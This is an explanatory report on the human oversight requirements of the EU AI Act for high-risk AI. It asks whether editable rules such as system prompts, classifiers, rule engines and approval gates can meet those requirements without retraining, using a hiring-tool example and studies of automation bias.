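# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and whether editable rules can provide it without retraining

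## What are high-risk AI systems, and what does it mean to control one without retraining?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, illustrates with examples. The highest level is a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring. The next level covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a set of requirements. Limited-risk systems have only transparency duties, and the Act sets no requirements for the rest.

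Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand, override and stop such a system while it is in use. According to the Commission's overview, one reason for such rules is that often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether the system has treated someone unfairly, for instance in hiring or in a claim for public benefits.

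Many of these systems now run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The companies that sell and use these systems steer them partly with written rules kept outside the model, which staff can edit in minutes. Retraining the model takes data, computing power and access that most users do not have. Sellers and buyers of high-risk systems therefore have a practical reason to ask whether people can meet the oversight requirement by editing the rules alone.

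### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI system takes this route if it is itself a product under one of those laws, or if its maker intends it as a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note, gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A feature that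 only assists users or improves performance does not count, even inside a regulated product.

The use route depends on Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of use cases, and a system is high-risk by this route only if it is intended for one of them. Under employment, for example, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

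The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define a system's intended purpose as the use that its maker describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a company's advertising shows recruiters using the product, hiring is part of the intended purpose even if the terms of service exclude it.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category. The maker has to show that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares an assessment, improves work that a person has already finished, or detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them. The exemption never covers a system that performs profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system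 goes on the market, and must register the system.

The European Commission's draft guidelines say that a company cannot avoid high-risk status by putting a person in charge of the final decision. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which human review of the output does not change. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so it cannot also be a way to avoid that status. The Commission does accept that human involvement can help show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

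The draft examples in the European Commission's *Employment* apply this to hiring. One example is a tool that scores and ranks CVs for recruiters, who remain free to review, override or add to its recommendations. The Commission still treats it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. This reasoning seems sound, because if adding a human approval step were enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, the oversight requirement would rarely apply to the systems that most need it.

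These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and closed its consultation in July, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that no final text had been adopted. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission has promised one by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Individual examples may well change, but the position on human involvement seems less likely to change because it follows closely from the wording of Article 6.

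### When the requirements apply

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Act as passed in 2024 originally set them to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. Standards matter because the law presumes that a system that conforms to them complies with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development. A company that designs oversight into a hiring tool today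 therefore works from the text of Article 14, without a harmonised standard to detail its requirements. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear.

A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt from these requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

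### Provider and deployer

The Act divides most duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Providers have the heavier duties. They decide whether the system is high-risk, design it to meet the requirements and take it through its conformity assessment. The deployer assigns human oversight of the system to a person, the overseer.

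A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. An employer that wants to write its own rules for a hiring tool therefore has to consider whether doing so would give it a provider's duties, as well as whether the rules work.

The provider of a high-risk system often builds it on a general-purpose language model that another company trained. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement. The provider is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence the provider needs and may keep it secret. An open model removes the secrecy, but its inner workings remain hard to interpret. The deployer's staff therefore have to oversee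 a system that its own provider only partly understands.

### Model, system and weights

The Act places separate duties on suppliers of AI models and suppliers of AI systems, but does not clearly distinguish the two. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for a clear distinction, then proposed their own. For present-day AI, they define a model as trained parameters together with their architecture, which specifies how the parameters combine to turn an input into an output. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts.

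The trained parameters are usually called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After release, the weights usually stay fixed, and each version of the model uses the same weights for every customer's requests.

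Retraining means any further training that changes the weights. It includes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples chosen for a particular purpose. Some fine-tuning methods keep the original weights unchanged and train a small additional set, called an adapter, that attaches to them. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and is useless on its own.

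A simple formula helps to keep the two kinds of change apart. Write the model's output as

output = *f*(*w*, *p*, *c*)

where *w* stands for the weights, *p* for the standing instructions and *c* for the case at hand, such as one applicant's CV. Retraining changes *w*. Editing an instruction changes *p*, and the same function then runs on a different input. The output can change a great deal either way, but after an edit to *p* anyone can read what changed and put the old text back. A change to *w* is a change to a mass of numbers that no one can read in that way.

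Sun and colleagues draw the boundary with a two-part test, under which something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The system prompt, a company's standing instructions to the model, therefore lies outside the model, as does a database of documents that the system consults while it runs. Filters that check inputs or outputs are harder to classify, because some consist of hand-written conditions and are plainly not models, while others are produced by training and have their own weights.

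Two cases show why the location of a fault matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had built around the model had elicited the content. Better instructions could plausibly have fixed that problem. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model's weights, and no instruction could have removed it from them.

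### The policy layer

The policy layer consists of written rules outside the model's weights and the software that applies them. People can change these rules without changing the model. Controlling a system without retraining means controlling it through this layer. The rules take four forms.

A system prompt rule is text that the model itself must interpret and follow, such as "judge applicants only on the criteria in the advertisement". A policy-reading classifier is a second model that reads a written policy and judges whether an input or output breaks it. People can rewrite the policy without retraining either model. A rule engine is ordinary software that uses fixed conditions to allow, block or change an action. For example, it can block any letter that lacks a contact address. An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it.

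EU legislators have already recognised controls that retrain a model and controls that don't. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 introduces a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Its recitals list possible safeguards, including refusal training, which changes the model's weights, and prompt guardrails and content filters, which operate at run time. The list concerns banned content, however, and does not determine how lawful high-risk systems should be overseen.

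### An example: software that ranks job applicants

An employer might buy a system to handle job applications. It reads each CV, compares it with the job description, ranks the applicants and drafts rejection letters for those near the bottom. The vendor built the system on a language model that another company had trained, and did no training of its own.

Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, examine a very similar design. Their system extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions and encodes it as lists of numbers. It then scores each applicant, either by measuring how similar these lists are or by asking a language model for a recommendation, and produces a shortlist. Human resources staff make the final decision.

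The employer's system is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, even if its recruiters are free to depart from the ranking. A vendor that sells the ranking and the rejection letters as one package probably cannot claim an exemption for the letters, because the draft guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system. The Commission's examples do exempt a tool that only sends applicants an acknowledgement of receipt.

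The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Assume that the system comes to market after 2 December 2027, so that the requirements apply in full. Its parts are then in these hands:

| Part | Where it sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | In the language model | The company that trained the model; the vendor, if it has the means to fine-tune |
| System prompt rules | In the vendor's software, which sends them to the model with each CV | The vendor; the employer, where the vendor lets customers edit them |
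| Classifier policy and rule engine | Between the model and the people who receive its output | The vendor; the employer, for any settings open to it |
| Approval gate | Between a drafted rejection and the applicant | The vendor or the employer, depending on the product |
| Overseer | In the employer's recruitment team | The employer, which assigns the person |

Suppose the overseer, a recruiter, notices that people who took several years off to raise children keep ranking near the bottom. She can move one of them up by hand and withhold the rejection letter. The employer can also add a rule against penalizing career breaks to the system prompt, and the model will receive it with the next CV. Neither step changes the model's weights, so any tendency to mark down career breaks that it learned in training remains.

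Supporters of editable rules can argue that Article 14 concerns what people can do with a system in use, and that readable rules, an approval gate and a way to stop the system give a recruiter those abilities without changing the model's weights. Sceptics can reply that a written rule helps only to the extent that the model follows it and the recruiter can notice when it fails, so the employer may have a careful rulebook and still not control the ranking.

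## What must a human overseer be able to do under the AI Act?

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can do the things the article describes. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint a suitable person, and the Act places no duties on the overseer herself. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and shows no changes to this article, so the Digital Omnibus left its wording unchanged.

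### Oversight while the system is in use

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Even thorough testing before sale cannot replace that oversight. The Act does not define "effectively".

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the hiring system, the main risk is discrimination, and a foreseeable misuse is a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain rank without opening their CVs. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm commentary from In Principle, describes oversight more broadly, as a way for people to keep their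 agency and the final say over how AI is used. But a recruiter who has the final say and never notices discrimination does little to reduce the specific risks Article 14(2) covers.

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, which a provider may combine. The provider builds the first type into the system before sale, when technically feasible, and identifies the second type before sale for the deployer to carry out. The hiring vendor might build in a hold on rejection letters and a stop control, and might instruct employers to have someone read a random sample of low-ranked CVs every week. Either way, the provider has to identify the measure in advance. A rule the employer thinks up later, such as the instruction about career breaks, fits this wording most easily if the vendor planned for customers to write rules and explained how.

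The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system that sends rejections by itself therefore needs stronger measures than one that gives a recruiter a list. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, adds that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its other checks and governance must be.

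Article 14(4) lists the abilities that the provider must enable the overseer to have, "as appropriate and proportionate". It seems more natural to read these words as governing how far each ability has to go than as permission to leave one out. For instance, a tool that ranks CVs only when a recruiter clicks a button needs a simpler stop function than one that works through applications overnight. The courts are unlikely to settle the point before the requirement starts to apply in December 2027.

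### The five abilities

AESIA sorts the five abilities in Article 14(4) into two groups. Points (a) and (c) concern the overseer's understanding of the system, and points (b), (d) and (e) concern her autonomy in relation to it.

Point (a) covers understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so that the overseer can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. In the hiring example, the recruiter would need to know what the ranking measures, which kinds of CV the system handles badly and what it never checks, such as whether a degree is genuine. An overseer does not have to understand the model's weights. The recruiter can't tell from one low-ranked applicant with a career break whether there is a pattern, so the system must show her how applicants with and without breaks rank over several hundred applications. The fault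 may also lie outside the model. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump whose hardware misreads a patient's blood values. The AI then proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it because no doctor has checked it.

Point (b) requires that the overseer can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. The Act singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as the hiring tool does. Because the provision requires only awareness, a vendor could argue that a warning on the screen and a page in the training material are enough, even if recruiters rely on the ranking as much as before. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because the vendor has to enable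 recruiters to stay aware of the bias, while the employer decides how many CVs they must review in an hour.

Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. In the design that Punzi and colleagues examined, a score such as 0.71 can express how similar an applicant's CV is to the job description. A recruiter who takes it for a 71% chance that the applicant would do the job well has misread it, even if the software worked perfectly. The Act qualifies this requirement with the phrase "the interpretation tools and methods available", so a provider probably does not have to supply explanations that nobody yet knows how to produce. AESIA goes further and expects the design to make the system's reasoning mechanisms interpretable as well as its results. A large language model would struggle to meet that standard. It can write a fluent justification for a ranking,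 but that text is also generated and may not reflect how the ranking came about. In Andrews's trade-press article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer warns that training overseers will achieve little where nobody can understand how a system reaches its decisions.

Point (d) gives the overseer the most direct power over outcomes. In any particular situation, she must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For a senior post, the recruiter might read every application herself without using the system. She might also disregard the ranking of one applicant, override another's by moving that applicant up the list, or reverse a rejection by withdrawing a letter that has already gone out. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight,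 has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Reversal is the hardest to provide, since an applicant may have accepted another job after reading the letter. The words "in any particular situation" limit the power to individual cases, so writing an instruction that changes how the system treats all future applicants is a different kind of action, even when the same recruiter writes it.

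Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the operation of the system as a whole or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. For a machine, a safe state usually means that nothing moves. For hiring software, it would have to mean that no more letters go out, that the remaining applications stay in the queue without anyone being rejected by default, and that the recruiter can see which letters went out before the halt. Cutting the power in the middle of a batch would not achieve this.

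### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people at a distance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the two may work for different organisations, one may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically.

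The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so this exception could make the rule much less effective in practice.

Article 14(5) does not cover the hiring system, but it shows that when legislators wanted people to confirm every output before anyone acted on it, they said so and specified how many people. Article 14 contains no such requirement for other high-risk systems. The vendor could therefore provide oversight by requiring a person to approve each rejection letter, but the AI Act does not prescribe this.

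### Constraints that the system cannot override

Recital 73 also describes a form of control that Article 14 does not spell out. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that a system responds to its human operator and has built-in operational constraints that it cannot override. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. A recital helps interpret the Act but creates no duties of its own, so a provider would not break the Act merely because its system lacked such a constraint.

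Still, only two of the four forms of editable rule clearly fit the recital's description, namely rule engines and technically enforced approval gates. If the vendor's rule engine releases a rejection letter only after a recruiter has approved it, the language model cannot get round the condition by producing different text, provided it has no other way to send mail. An approval gate enforced in the same way is equally strong. A system prompt rule such as "never send a letter without approval" has no such enforcement, so if the model fails to follow it, nothing else holds the letter back. A policy-reading classifier is separate from the main model, which therefore cannot simply switch it off, but the classifier may misjudge a letter and let it through.

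### Duties that make oversight possible

Oversight is one of several safeguards, and Article 9(5) sets their order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

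This order limits how much a provider can leave to the overseer. If the hiring vendor knows that its system marks down career breaks and could reduce the effect by design, it cannot simply warn recruiters to look out for it. Article 9(5) refers to the system's design and does not mention weights, so a rule in the system prompt can plausibly count as design, as can fine-tuning the model. The provision does not rank the two, but the vendor has to show that its choice reduces the risk.

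Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. For the hiring tool, a useful log would show each ranking, each override and the rules in force at the time. Article 12 does not mention rule versions, but without a record of them the recruiter could not tell whether a change in the rankings came from last week's edit or from a different set of applicants. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

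The overseer should get much of what she needs to know from the instructions for use, which Article 13 regulates. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people and help deployers interpret its output. They must describe the oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment. A vendor that lets employers edit rules would have good reason to explain in them which rules employers may edit and what effects to expect.

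Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the deployer must also follow the instructions, implement the oversight measures, make sure that the input data suit the purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The duty concerning input data applies only as far as the deployer controls them. An employer that suspends the hiring tool because of a risk must also inform the vendor and the supervisory authority.

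Article 26 requires the overseer to have the authority to act. A recruiter can lack that authority even if the vendor supplies a working stop button and the employer names her as someone who may press it. This happens if she needs her manager's permission first, or if her performance review counts every override as a delay. The employer is responsible for this failure, and the vendor can't correct it through software.

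### Approving a decision and correcting one

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, predates the AI Act and also limits automated decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. This right belongs to the person affected, such as a job applicant, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act covers what the overseer must be able to do. An employer may have to comply with both.

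Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference between the two provisions by asking what would happen if the human did nothing. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, as when the hiring system holds each rejection letter until the recruiter approves it. Baum and Laux compare her to a gate. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them, which they compare to a switch. The recruiter has this role if the letters go out after 48 hours unless she objects. An older scale of automation treats the two arrangements as neighbouring levels, although the human's role in them differs in kind.

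Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a gate, since a human has to take part in the decision. Baum and Laux argue that "effectively overseen" in Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch, operated by someone who is prepared to use it. If a recruiter has to approve 300 letters and does so without reading them, the process has a gate but no oversight. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

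The contrast is useful, though probably too sharp as a description of the law. Kutterer points out in Andrews that the GDPR already requires a "meaningful" level of human involvement, so mere approval may not satisfy its Article 22 either. Article 14 of the AI Act also covers approval steps, since Article 14(5) requires confirmation by two people and Article 14(4)(b) refers expressly to systems that support human decisions. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explicate the Act's own terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles. But a recruiter who approves letters is part of the process she is supposed to watch, so she can lose the distance that oversight requires. Baum and Laux suggest having other people review patterns across many decisions, and designing the system to show where the operator's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

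Long use of a system can have a similar effect. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose idea of a dangerous patient has gradually come to match the warning system's predictions. She can still override an alert, but she no longer judges it independently. A recruiter who has read CVs in ranked order for two years may be in the same position.

If the employer chooses a switch, letters that go out by default might satisfy Article 14 as long as the recruiter can really monitor and stop them, but still be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even an approval gate may not prevent this. In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a ranking of job applicants the same way, but it would have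 a reason to if recruiters hardly ever departed from the ranking.

Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by when the person acts. In the synchronous mode, she can intervene before an output takes effect, as when a batch of letters waits overnight for her review. In the asynchronous mode, she reviews past decisions and changes how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory mode, she sets limits before the system acts and revises them as she sees how it behaves. Editing the rule on career breaks seems to fit the anticipatory mode, as long as the employer makes the edit for its own use of the tool and keeps checking the results. Only the synchronous mode lets her change the decision about a particular applicant. Baum and Laux leave open whether anticipatory control counts as oversight in a given case, which depends on whether the person can also monitor the system and intervene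 well enough to reduce its risks.

### What makes oversight effective

Melanie Fink analyses the word "effective" in a book chapter that Leiden University (2026) summarises. She groups the Act's requirements by whether they concern the overseer's authority, understanding of the system or working environment. In the hiring example, the vendor has most influence over understanding, while the employer controls authority and most of the working environment. A vendor could therefore deliver a well-designed product that nobody oversees effectively. Fink also cautions against assuming that a human in the loop makes decisions safer or fairer.

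Baum and Laux include results in their definition of an overseer, who must be systematically prepared for the role and able to monitor consciously and intervene so as to substantially reduce the AI's risks. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define precisely, because there is no established measure of what is safe enough and because the effect of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and setting.

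That makes compliance difficult to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests. An inspector with a checklist can confirm in an afternoon that the hiring tool has an override function and a training manual, but learns little about whether recruiters catch bad rankings. In an empirical test, the inspector might plant faulty rankings among real ones and count how many the recruiters notice. Such a test costs far more, and its result may not carry over to an employer where each recruiter handles twice as many applications.

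The wording of Article 14 supports a position between these two. It requires that people "can" effectively oversee the system and that overseers are "enabled" to do certain things, so they must be able to oversee it, but the article does not guarantee that they will catch every error. But if ordinary recruiters with reasonable time and training regularly missed serious errors, it would be hard to argue that they could oversee the system effectively. Some evidence from real users therefore seems necessary, at least for systems with serious consequences.

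### The missing standard and guidelines

A single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, was originally meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and both AESIA and VDE describe it that way. The standards committee has since divided the work. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* now lists that draft as covering only logging and gives 28 May 2026 as the start of its public enquiry. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) relates it to Article 12. Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the German edition of Part 3 on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October.

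The table of contents of Part 3 follows Article 14 closely and in places goes beyond it. The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act refers only to awareness of it. Other clauses cover reaction time, overloaded overseers, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and limits on the risk that may remain when a provider relies on measures the deployer carries out. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. None of these headings refers to rules that people set in advance, though the clause on deployers' measures might leave room for them.

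The draft could become a standard fairly quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of Europe's standards organisations, decided that some delayed AI standards may skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with the comments left for the next version. Even after publication, the standard would carry a legal presumption of compliance only once the European Commission had reviewed it and the EU's Official Journal had listed it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities would then have to prove that a system built to the standard breaks the law.

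The European Commission has also promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, to complement its draft on classification. These guidelines do not seem to have appeared by late November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported a narrower document, a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, open for comment until 15 January 2027. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must complete this assessment before they use an Annex III system, and describe in it how they will carry out human oversight. An ordinary private employer does not have to complete one for its hiring software.

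## Do human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a competent person with a working override will notice when a high-risk system goes wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people faulty AI advice and measuring how often they follow it. In hiring and in medicine, people followed much of the faulty advice, even when they had training, long experience or an explicit warning. They tended to do better when the software gave them something specific to check.

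### Biased advice about job applicants

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) recounts an early experiment of this kind, which Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran in 2019. Lay participants estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. The score also tended to push their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones.

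*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in hiring, with 528 online participants in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so that the researchers could discard answers from people who weren't paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI advice, which let them set how strongly it favoured one group.

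Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, at levels the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices closely matched it. They favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs about 75% of the time when the AI did so about 74% of the time. When the AI recommended only one group for these jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even people who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions.

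The four candidates were equally qualified, so a recruiter checking one shortlist would have found nothing wrong with it. The discrimination appeared only across many shortlists. The participants were not professional recruiters and had no stake in the outcome, so the 90% figure may not apply to a real personnel department.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a larger experiment with professionals, which they ran at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could return money to a lender. The researchers then trained software to use personal characteristics to predict who would do well. One version, which used gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.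 A "fair" version left out both characteristics.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they picked had performed well. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the discriminatory one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

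The warning did not prevent the effect. Professionals working without AI favoured women and Germans, while those using the discriminatory version favoured men and Germans, as the software did. The fair version removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap.

Yet even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair version no more often than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. An employer whose recruiters override its hiring tool in four cases out of ten could mistake this for vigorous oversight, even if the overrides have nothing to do with the tool's errors.

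### Wrong advice to doctors

Medical test cases have a known diagnosis, so researchers can insert an error and measure directly whether a doctor accepts it. This is harder in hiring, where people can often dispute whether an employer should have rejected a particular applicant.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's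 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because it includes the three cases where both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

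Experience helps human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When they were wrong, the share fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

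Wrong advice from an AI system can thus make people less accurate than they would be without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, describes a study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

All these figures come from tests in which the AI made many errors. Its advice was wrong in half of the Pakistani cases and in 30% of the later mammograms. A hiring tool that made so many mistakes would probably not stay on the market. When errors are rare, a reviewer has less reason to be suspicious, so detection rates in actual use could well be lower.

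*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three laboratory runs in which a person worked with several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the specialised agents. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could tell when a result made no physical sense. Three runs are too few to establish a reliable detection rate, but the results suggest that a person who catches only a small share of errors can still be useful if software would miss those errors.

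### Whether a person improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a recruiter does when accepting or rejecting an applicant.

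The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

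If this is right, oversight becomes harder as models improve. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 doctors, published in 2024, that fits this pattern. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

These results do not show that human oversight is useless, because they mostly measure average performance, whereas Article 14 is about reducing risks. An overseer who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents its most harmful errors, but few of these experiments count harmful errors separately. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled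 also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

### Oversight as an excuse

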